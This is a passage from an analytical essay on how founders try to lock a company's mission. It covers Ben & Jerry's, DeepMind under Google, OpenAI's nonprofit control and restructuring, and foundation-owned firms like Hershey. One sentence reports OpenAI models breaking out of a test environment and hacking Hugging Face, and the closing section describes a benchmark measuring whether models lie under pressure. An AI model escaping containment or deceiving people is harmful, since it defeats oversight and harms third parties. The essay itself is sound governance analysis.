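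Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a related arbitration but did not say which side called him. His role is a reason to check the paper's account against the directors' filings, though most of its facts come from contracts and court papers that anyone can consult.

Fried and Reiter are largely right about Israel itself. The directors wanted the sales to stop, and Zinger can now continue them for as long as he likes. The directors could point to the English trademarks he did not receive and the money they won for Palestinian farmers, but they had set out to achieve neither. They seem to have overestimated their power, which depended on Unilever carrying out their decisions.

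The verdict on the whole arrangement is less convincing, because a board that influenced a multinational's decisions for two decades did much of what its founders wanted. Fried and Reiter also treat Ben & Jerry's as a test of guardians whom investors cannot remove. If Magnum's term limits turn out to be lawful, the owner could have removed most of these guardians all along, and the case is weaker evidence about guardians who are truly secure. Fried and Reiter anticipate this objection and answer that the legality is still in dispute, and that everyone behaved for more than four years as if Unilever could not remove the directors. That explains the damage to investors, but it doesn't show that a secure board would have failed in the same way, because a secure board might have been able to stop the transfer to Zinger.

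### DeepMind's conditions

DeepMind's founders also sold to a much larger company and asked it to protect their mission. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the London AI laboratory in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The two main conditions the founders obtained were that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that an ethics board would oversee the technology's use.

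Neither Google nor DeepMind published the terms. In 2019 the Economist's magazine *1843* reported that they had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, under which the ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper this would be a far stronger right than anything Ben & Jerry's directors had, because it gave control of the product, not only a veto over how managers used it. But it would matter only once AGI existed, and the two companies might well disagree about when that was.

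Google never said who sat on the ethics board. Parmy Olson, a journalist who wrote a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, described an early board meeting that Elon Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. A few months later, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor to DeepMind. An overseer needs to know a laboratory's secrets, and most people who understand them well enough have interests of their own in the field.

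The founders then spent years negotiating with Google for legal independence, Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021. They wanted a separate structure of the kind nonprofits use, and argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google said it had invested too much to give up control. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, and the Journal reported that a council made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

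DeepMind depended on Google's money, which made Google's position hard to resist. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year its parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. An independent DeepMind would have needed another funder for its researchers and computers, or a promise from Google to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, which made separation even harder.

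Outsiders cannot tell whether Google has kept the military condition from DeepMind's 2014 sale. In 2024 *Time* reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organizations, and Google dropped its public pledge on weapons the following year. The private condition might still apply to DeepMind's technology, it might have lapsed, or Google might read it as covering only what DeepMind had built before merging with Google Brain.

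| | Ben & Jerry's, 2000 | DeepMind, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms | A merger contract that anyone can now read | A reported agreement that neither side has published |
| Who guarded the mission | A board whose independent members chose their successors | An ethics board with undisclosed members |
| Guardians' main power | Objecting to decisions on the mission, products and trademarks | Reported control of any future AGI |
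| Who controlled the money | The buyer | The buyer |
| Who could sue | The directors on a few points, but not in the company's name | Unknown |
| How the buyer prevailed | New bylaws, control of funding and a dispute over standing | It ended the talks and kept ownership |

Ben & Jerry's sellers put their terms in a written agreement that the public can read. As a result, journalists and judges could compare Magnum's conduct with specific wording, and the dispute brought Unilever and Magnum years of litigation and bad publicity. Google faced nothing comparable for ending its talks with DeepMind.

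The timing of the two negotiations also differed. Unilever made its concessions while it was still competing to buy Ben & Jerry's and could have lost the deal by refusing. DeepMind's founders asked for legal independence when Google already owned the company. They could threaten to resign, which might have hurt Google badly, but they could no longer sell to someone else.

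## Nonprofit control and its revision at OpenAI

Unlike DeepMind, whose founders spent years asking its owner to give up control, OpenAI began without an owner. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI has since changed its structure twice, in 2019 and 2025, and both times it said it needed more money.

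### How a nonprofit parent locks a mission

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so nobody can buy a majority of its votes. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose and usually choose their own successors. A nonprofit can own a business and sell part of it to investors, but those investors cannot replace the nonprofit's board.

A nonprofit has no owners, so someone outside it has to hold its directors to its purpose. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also oversees OpenAI's charitable assets, because the company is based there. Neither official gains financially if the directors give way to investors.

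This arrangement is better at protecting a charity's assets than at directing its board's decisions, especially when the wording is as loose as "when applicable" in OpenAI's founding certificate.

### Investors with a limit on their profits

OpenAI at first lived on donations, including $38 million from Elon Musk. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that this had not lasted because the board saw by 2018 that rising costs threatened the mission. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. If OpenAI could not pay for computers and engineers, the lawyers argued, richer companies with no such mission would overtake it.

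In 2019 the board created a for-profit subsidiary that adopted the nonprofit's mission and stayed under its control. Investors and employees could own stakes in the subsidiary, but OpenAI capped their returns at up to 100 times the investment, and the nonprofit would receive the rest. An investor who put in $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

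OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit, and that its duty to the mission came before making one. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also reserved the commercial rights to AGI for the nonprofit and the rest of humanity.

The cap was meant to limit how much investors could gain by pushing OpenAI to earn more. But a cap of 100 times the investment takes effect only after an extraordinary success, and until then a capped investor has the same financial incentives as an ordinary stockholder.

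### November 2023

The nonprofit's board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Investors had no vote, and the directors did not need anyone else's consent.

Within three days of Altman's dismissal, nearly all the employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year and supplied the computers it ran on. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the employees' letter although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

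The board kept its legal power throughout those five days, but if it had refused to give way, it would have controlled a company with almost no staff.

### Employees and suppliers as "superstakeholders"

The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) uses this episode to argue that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. If a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to make it more profitable and more harmful, a small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because one person's shares will hardly affect the result. Boards that fear such bids choose the more profitable course before a bidder appears.

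OpenAI and Anthropic responded to this threat by reducing shareholders' power. But both had given large stakes to employees and to the technology companies that supplied their computing power, groups the article calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also stop the company's work. Altman had once acknowledged that losing Microsoft's servers would paralyze OpenAI.

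In February 2024, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. A stake worth $1 million at the old price would sell for about $2.8 million. During the crisis, outside investors had been backing out of such sales and considering whether to value their OpenAI stakes at zero.

OpenAI's lawyers called the idea that employees had acted for money an "outrageous claim" and saw no reason to doubt that their support for Altman was genuine. Both loyalty and money gave employees a reason to want him back, so the episode can't show which mattered more. The answer would affect the remedy, because changing how a company pays its staff does little if they are acting out of loyalty to its leader.

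The article discusses two changes to pay and funding. A company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would then largely set everyone's pay. Share awards also usually last about three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. A company could instead borrow from investors who care about the mission, and pay staff and suppliers in cash. In one version, the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Like the exit fee described earlier, this dilutes the shares of the people who pressed for the exit. But it is difficult to find enough lenders who will accept a low return. OpenAI had already concluded that donors and capped investors could not meet its costs.

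### Did the structure fail, or the board?

Other people blame the directors. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, reported in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their authority but hastily, without warning important stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust rather than concern about product safety. On this account, a board with a documented case and a successor whom employees respected might have succeeded in removing Altman.

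Fried and Reiter also criticize the directors, but they attribute the directors' conduct to OpenAI's structure, as they did with Ben & Jerry's. One former director defended the decision, saying it was meant to strengthen OpenAI and that the nonprofit mission "comes first".

If the superstakeholder argument is right, even a careful board would lose to employees whose savings depend on the chief executive, whereas better preparation would have saved the directors if they were the problem. The secrecy surely made things worse, since employees had no reason to accept an unexplained loss. But a full explanation would not have restored the value of their shares or stopped Microsoft from offering them jobs. A board in this position probably needs both a convincing public case and some way for the company to survive if many people leave.

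In response, OpenAI changed its board more than its structure. Within months it had added five independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. The new directors came mostly from government and the technology industry, whereas those they replaced had focused more on AI safety.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would receive a stake in the new company but would no longer oversee it.

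The reason was again the need for capital. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had done so on the condition that OpenAI promptly change its structure. Meta was planning to spend up to $65 billion in a year, and Google $75 billion. The competition was real, but OpenAI had also accepted funding terms that made it expensive to keep the old structure.

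In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the plan. They objected that a corporate board unaccountable to the public would make every important decision. They also wanted Bonta to value the charity's assets properly and move them to independent charities. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February. OpenAI called the offer a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising.

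On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later its lawyers told Bonta that the petitioners had misunderstood, because nobody was proposing to end that control. This was true by then, but the petition came before the change, and the Delaware Department of Justice confirmed that OpenAI's first proposal would have removed the nonprofit from its oversight role.

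OpenAI said it changed its mind after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 with her own lawyers and a financial adviser. She and Bonta could influence the plan without winning a lawsuit, because OpenAI wanted to satisfy its investors soon and a legal challenge from either state could have delayed it for years. An attorney general may be too busy to police a charity from day to day, but has considerable power when the charity wants approval.

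### What the Foundation may appoint, remove and veto

Both officials let the revised plan go ahead on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a PBC called OpenAI Group. The officials' conditions are in a Delaware statement and in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. OpenAI also promised to stay in California, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

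| Decision | The Foundation's power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | Sole power | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Removing them | May remove them | Others can remove them too |
| Releasing a model | Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | The committee has to decide to act |
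| Changing the mission or selling the company | Consent rights, as OpenAI's lawyers described the plan in May 2025 | The Foundation can agree |
| Reducing the Foundation's own rights | The attorneys general get 21 days' notice | They may have to go to court to stop it |

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, pointed out that the Foundation shares the power to remove directors, so others might dismiss a director whom it wants to keep. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, however, which makes such a dismissal much less useful to investors.

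These rights do not depend on how much of the company the Foundation owns. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) explains that they come from a special Class N share. The Foundation also owns ordinary stock, about 26% of the company after the restructuring, but could sell all of it and still control the board. Investors cannot vote to remove the Foundation's directors, whereas Anthropic's trustees can be overridden.

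The more serious weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, found that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board. One was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The other was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second such director. The Foundation's directors can dismiss members of the company's board, but if that board made a reckless decision, nine of the 11 would have to judge their own conduct.

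Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board did try to assert its authority in November 2023, but the result does little to refute him. Kolter's position partly answers Weissman's criticism. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and must receive the information its directors get, so the committee should not have to rely on managers to report dangers.

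Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider in the restructuring. OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere if it has a dispute with Microsoft, although it also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The agreement did not give the Foundation a comparable way to respond to a mass resignation.

### The rule for safety and security decisions

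Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance the mission against the interests of stockholders and other people, but on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission. Delaware's condition bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

Suppose a three-month delay would cost stockholders $10 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident. The directors of an ordinary PBC could decide that the reduction was not worth the money, but OpenAI's directors cannot consider the $10 billion. The Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) counted 20 concessions in the two agreements and called this restriction the most important.

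Directors could still consider money by treating it as necessary to the mission. OpenAI has argued since 2019 that it cannot serve humanity unless it keeps up with richer and less careful rivals. A director who accepts this can vote to release the model on the grounds that losing $10 billion would harm the mission, without mentioning stockholders. The argument may sometimes be correct, but the rule still requires directors to make it openly, and an attorney general who reads the board's records can ask what evidence they had.

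Somebody also has to decide which decisions the rule covers, because OpenAI's articles of incorporation, as Bracy and Aguilar noted, do not define "safety and security decisions". Releasing a model that might help build weapons is clearly one, and setting the price of a ChatGPT subscription is not. It is less clear whether the rule covers moving half the safety researchers' computing power to a new product, or shortening a testing schedule to match a rival's launch. If the directors classify these as business decisions, they can go back to balancing. It would be safer to treat a decision as covered whenever the safety committee asks.

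Delaware also required the company to use the principles in the OpenAI Charter, which include the old promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. That promise had only been a public statement. OpenAI has now told a state official that it will apply the promise, though it is still as hard to test as before.

### What ended in 2025

| Commitment from 2019 | After October 2025 |
|---|---|
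| Investors' returns stop at a cap, and the nonprofit gets the rest | Ordinary shares with no cap, including the Foundation's own |
| The mission comes before profit in every decision | The mission alone counts on safety and security, and directors balance interests elsewhere |
| The nonprofit's board manages the whole enterprise | The Foundation chooses the directors, who run the company |
| Commercial rights to AGI stay with the nonprofit and humanity | Microsoft's revised license covers models developed after AGI |

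The cap was the most valuable of these if OpenAI succeeds beyond most people's expectations. Suppose capped investors and employees could together have received at most $1 trillion, ignoring the nonprofit's own capped stake. If the company paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the old rules, while a 26% stake would give it $312 billion. If the company paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the old rules, while the stake would give it only $2.6 trillion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion.

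So the Foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes a very large but ordinary company, and much worse off if AGI creates the enormous wealth that the cap was designed to share. OpenAI can fairly reply that a claim on trillions in the distant future is worth little if nobody will fund the company in the meantime. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly 0.02% of the stake's value, though it had held the stake for only two months.

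### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. In April 2025 Bonta's office refused to make him a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the state's behalf. Musk therefore had to rely on his own rights as a donor, and OpenAI disputed that his gifts had created a trust he could enforce.

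The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Elon Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

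Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal. He is right that it did not settle the main question, whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadline. The court also did not decide whether a donor who sues in time can enforce such a promise. The judgment stands unless an appeals court reverses it.

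The deadline for suing seriously hinders anyone who wants to enforce a mission. Suppose a donor has three years to sue over each breach, and a company moves away from its purpose in six yearly steps. The first steps look minor, so a donor who sued over them would seem unreasonable. By the sixth year the pattern is obvious, but it is too late to challenge the early steps. OpenAI changed in public over many years, which made it easier to argue that Musk should have acted sooner. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, so public officials can wait longer than donors to see where the changes lead.

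The attorneys general of Delaware and California have continued to scrutinize OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Baker (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware had since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Bracy and Aguilar wrote that Bonta's office in California had confirmed its own ongoing investigation. A subpoena can force OpenAI to produce records that no donor or customer could demand, though it doesn't show that the company broke the agreement.

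### The planned stock listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing. It had not chosen a date, and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety and alignment work (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*).

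Money may also have played a part. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By December it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, and in the meantime was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) attributes the cut to weaker investor interest than OpenAI had expected.

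None of these announcements changed the Foundation's powers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY did join OpenAI's boards in July. Bracy and Aguilar's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI fully discloses how nonprofit control could affect investors. The coalition expects many buyers to be surprised that a charity can put its mission above the share price. A clear warning would also help the Foundation, because stockholders who had read it could hardly complain later that a safety decision had cost them money.

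## Companies owned by foundations and trusts

Charities controlled companies long before the OpenAI Foundation did. Some have kept control for generations, so mission locks can evidently last, at least for some missions. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) puts the Carlsberg Foundation's control of the Danish brewer Carlsberg at 146 years.

### Three forms of ownership

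In the simplest form of foundation ownership, a founder permanently gives a company's shares to a foundation, whose board must use them for the purposes in its charter. The Danish economist Steen Thomsen points out that the founder's descendants can no longer inherit or divide the shares. The board members would receive none of the money from a sale, so a high offer gives them no personal financial reason to accept.

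In Denmark, where this form is most common, a government agency supervises foundations that control companies. Philea (2026), an association of European foundations, describes a model law that would require at least three board members and make them responsible for overseeing the company as well as the foundation.

Fried and Reiter describe four well-known companies that use some version of this arrangement:

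| Company | Who controls the votes | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker | A foundation, which appoints most of the directors | The foundation and public stockholders |
| Hershey, an American chocolate maker | A charitable trust with about 80% of the votes | The trust, which funds a school, and public stockholders |
| Bosch, a German engineering group | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes (the founder's descendants have 7%) | Mainly a charitable foundation, which owns about 94% of the equity |
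| Patagonia, an American maker of outdoor clothing | A purpose trust with all the votes | A nonprofit that owns all the nonvoting shares |

At Novo Nordisk and Hershey, the body that controls the company also depends on it for income. Bosch and Patagonia give control and income to separate bodies, so the people who vote do not need dividends to pay for a charity's programs. The family that founded Patagonia set up its structure in 2022 and still helps guide it. Patagonia's trust, like Anthropic's, is not a charity.

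These structures are less common in the United States, partly because of tax law. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) noted that US tax law heavily penalizes foundations that hold a controlling stake of 20% or more in a business. Hershey's trust is exempt. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) says that Congress apparently created the exemption partly for the trust's benefit.

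### Survival and profits

Thomsen and his co-authors followed 394 Danish companies owned by foundations from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of companies with other kinds of owners. They estimated that a foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. They counted closures and takeovers as failures to survive.

The comparison overstates the advantage of foundation ownership, because founders typically hand over a company when it is about 30 years old, and companies that failed earlier never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among companies that reached 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

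Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less. Equity, the share of assets not financed with debt, averaged 52%, compared with 42% at other companies. Their managers generally stayed longer but were more likely than managers at family firms to leave after a year of losses, so the foundations were evidently not just passive owners.

However, Thomsen and colleagues found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in the yearly risk of closure or takeover. A committed owner of any kind may provide much of the stability.

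Economists have traditionally expected foundation-owned companies to be less profitable, since nobody at the top gains personally from higher profits. Hansmann and Thomsen, in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, called it surprising that earlier studies had found them as profitable as other companies on average. Using data on listed companies in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020, Schröder and Thomsen matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry. The foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets, and investors valued them more highly relative to those assets.

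Neither study can show that the foundations caused these results, because the companies given to foundations may already have been different from the rest. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies are cautious and have a 70% chance of surviving, while the other 800 are bold and have a 20% chance. If the founders of 100 cautious companies give them to foundations, about 70% of the foundation-owned companies will survive, compared with about 26% of the rest, even though the foundations have no effect. Schröder and Thomsen tried several statistical corrections for this problem, but they acknowledged that a founder's choice is "clearly non-random" and depends on things like company culture that are hard to measure.

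Foundations that own companies, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped pay for the 2025 study. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine such foundations had supported the earlier study, a fact missing from the original article. A replication by researchers with other funding would be valuable, though the funding does not make the results wrong.

### Hershey's attempted sale

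Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine founded a boarding school for orphan boys in Pennsylvania in 1909. In 1918 he gave its trust nearly everything he owned, including his stock in the chocolate company. By 2002 the trust was worth $5.8 billion, with 57% of that in Hershey stock. It owned about 32% of the company's shares but held 77% of the votes, because some of its shares carried extra votes.

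The trustees thought it was dangerous to depend so heavily on one company. A fund split equally among ten unrelated but equally promising companies has the same expected return as a fund that owns one of them, with a tenth of the variance. Enron's collapse had just shown how quickly a large company could fail, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged the trustees to diversify. The trust deed did not require them to keep the stock.

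On July 25, 2002, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the trustees planned to sell the company. Its shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 that day. People in the town of Hershey organized a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale and went to court. He conceded that the trust's holdings were imprudently concentrated but saw no need to hurry. He also argued that the public was the true beneficiary of every charitable trust. The trustees replied that the public benefited from the school, not from the particular assets the trust owned.

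At the hearing, a former chief executive of Hershey predicted that a buyer would cut jobs and close plants. On September 4 the judge temporarily blocked the sale, citing a "symbiotic relationship among the School, the community, and the Company". He added that the trust's income had always covered the school's costs. The chewing gum maker Wrigley then offered $12.5 billion, about $89 a share, and promised to keep the local factories open. The trustees rejected the offer ten to seven. An appeals court upheld the injunction the next day, and the shares fell to $65.

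Pennsylvania soon made any future sale harder with a law, signed that November, that requires trustees in this position to notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling control. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the sale is necessary, for example to avoid impairing the charity's purpose. A high price would not meet that standard. The state thus imposed a demanding exit condition where the deed had left the trustees free to sell. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* notes that Hershey himself had considered selling more than once.

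### What blocking the sale cost

Klick and Sitkoff estimated the loss by separating the effect of the sale announcement from general movements in the stock market. They found that the announcement raised Hershey's value by 25.5%. From this they calculated that blocking the sale cost stockholders $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust.

These dollar figures appear too high. Klick and Sitkoff applied the 25.5% to the company's market value after the jump, $10.7 billion, but they should have used the value before it, about $8.5 billion. That gives a loss of roughly $2.2 billion for all stockholders and $700 million for the trust.

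They also described the stockholders' loss as a loss to society, which is harder to establish. Part of the stockholders' gain would have come from workers if the buyer would have saved money by closing plants, or from the buyer's own stockholders if it was overpaying. Better management would have been a real gain to society, but the share price does not show how much of the increase came from that.

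The people who fought the sale did not get lasting protection for jobs either. In 2007, with the trust still in control, Hershey announced plant closings, layoffs and a new factory in Mexico. Restricting who can own a company is a poor substitute for a commitment to specific conduct, such as keeping plants open.

Fisher's intervention also complicates the case for relying on public officials. His office had encouraged the trustees to diversify, but he opposed them when doing so became unpopular, during an election he went on to lose. Klick and Sitkoff therefore worried about attorneys general who intervene for political reasons, as well as those who neglect charities.

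### When a court may change the purpose

Under the charity-law doctrine of cy-près ("as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charity's assets if its purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful. For example, if a trust exists to treat a disease that has been eradicated, a court might direct its money to treating a related disease. The attorney general can usually take part in the case and object.

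A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how trustees pursue a purpose without changing the purpose itself. Suppose a deed forbids trustees to sell shares in a company that is now failing. If the founder did not foresee the failure and obeying the rule would seriously harm the charity, a court can allow the sale. Hershey's trustees did not need this doctrine in 2002, because their deed already let them sell.

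The history of Hershey's deed shows how much a trust's purpose can change while remaining recognizable. The school originally admitted only poor, healthy, white boys aged four to eight whose fathers had died. A 1933 court decree raised the age limit and admitted children whose mothers had died. Further changes removed the racial restriction in 1970 and, in 1976, opened the school to girls and to children whose living parents were not caring for them adequately. The school still houses and educates children in need.

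Under cy-près, a charity that a court excuses from its original purpose must still devote all its assets to a similar one, whereas impracticability can release a party to a contract altogether. A judge with no stake in the outcome decides whether the conditions for changing the purpose have been met and approves the new one. Anthropic's own board made both decisions about the promise to pause.

The trigger for cy-près has become easier to meet. Model rules from the early 2000s also allow it when a purpose has become wasteful because a charity has far more money than it can usefully spend. Hershey's trust might qualify, since Klick and Sitkoff reported that it had about $8.8 billion for roughly 1,700 students, or more than $5 million each. Spending some of that on other poor children would probably do more good. But it takes more judgment to decide that a purpose is wasteful than that it is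 impossible, and a rich charity will attract people with their own ideas about how to use its money.

These doctrines apply to charitable purposes, so the trustees of the purpose trusts at Anthropic and Patagonia cannot count on them. They have to rely mainly on whatever amendment procedure the trust deeds provide.

### Missions that need the profits

Fried and Reiter argue that the experience of Hershey and Novo Nordisk should not reassure investors in OpenAI. Hershey's trustees need money for a school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to support medical research and humanitarian work, which it funds with money from the company. If either company gave up profits, its owner could do less for its mission. OpenAI's mission may require it to hold back a profitable product, which would put the OpenAI Foundation in direct conflict with investors.

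Their argument about conflicts with investors may also explain why these locks have lasted. Investors have little reason to attack an owner that wants the company to make money, and the owner rarely has to choose between its mission and its income.

Hershey supports only part of this explanation. In 2002 the trustees thought a sale would best serve the trust's mission of supporting the school, and other stockholders wanted it too. The town, the attorney general and the courts opposed the sale, so the trust kept the company. Shared financial interests can explain why the trust had not restrained the company for moral reasons, but not why the trust still owns it.

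An owner can also need a company's profits without wanting to maximize the company's value. After the Second World War, Milton Hershey's successor worried so much about the trust's income that he rationed chocolate instead of building factories to meet demand. He also built silos to store a huge reserve of cocoa beans. A school that depends on dividends may prefer steady income to the riskier growth that investors might welcome.

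Another reason foundations tend to keep their companies may be that they exist to do so. The first objective of Novo Nordisk's foundation is to provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research activities, and Fried and Reiter observe that the foundation achieves this simply by keeping control. Thomsen and colleagues likewise describe preserving the company as the most important goal of such foundations.

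Even so, Fried and Reiter's main conclusion holds up well. Schröder and Thomsen found that companies owned by charitable foundations performed at least as well as those owned by foundations that benefit a family. Charity is therefore compatible with profit, at least when the owner spends the money outside the company. But a 70% survival rate among Danish companies is little evidence of how long an owner would last if it might refuse to sell the company's best product.

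Patagonia is a closer comparison, because a clothing company with environmental aims might have to sell less to meet them. But its ownership structure dates only from 2022, and it has no outside investors. Bosch has a longer history, but its charitable foundation is funded by distributions from the company, as Hershey's school is. None of the four shows that a mission lock can last for decades in a company that has outside investors and repeatedly gives up large profits.

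### The price of having no investors

Bosch and Patagonia have the strongest mission locks of the four because they have no outside investors who could vote against the mission or sue over its cost. They also cannot sell shares to the public without bringing in such investors, so they have to fund growth from profits, loans or donations.

This would severely limit an AI developer. Fried and Reiter note that Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. A company that set aside $1 billion of profit this year, and increased that amount by 10% each year, would need nearly 15 years to accumulate as much. Borrowing could shorten the wait, but lenders want steady income, and a company that might have to withhold its main product cannot promise that.

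Thomsen and colleagues warned that foundation ownership does not suit every company, because a foundation-owned company needs enough equity and cash to pay for much of its own expansion. Among larger Danish companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on an index of long-term investment, although the data on research spending were poor. Schröder and Thomsen, by contrast, found that private foundation-owned companies invested more than listed ones. Both results could be right, since companies that can pay for their investments out of profits have less reason to list.

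The timing of the gift also matters. Milton Hershey gave his company away when his stock was worth $60 million, and Patagonia was about half a century old when its owners gave it up. Both companies could already support themselves without investors. An AI developer needs the most outside money before it reaches that point, and by then investors own most of it. If Anthropic's seven controlling founders gave their entire stake to a foundation, the foundation would receive only about a tenth of any dividends and would still need special voting shares to control the company.

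## How to write an exit clause that still binds

An AI developer that needs billions from investors cannot copy Bosch's or Patagonia's ownership structure, so the wording of its promises matters more. Including a precise number in a promise helps, but xAI showed in 2025 that a number alone achieves little.

### A clear limit that xAI exceeded

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 20, 2025 made the release of any model conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a 1,000-question test that compares what a model says when pressured to lie with what it says when asked neutral questions. In one case, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

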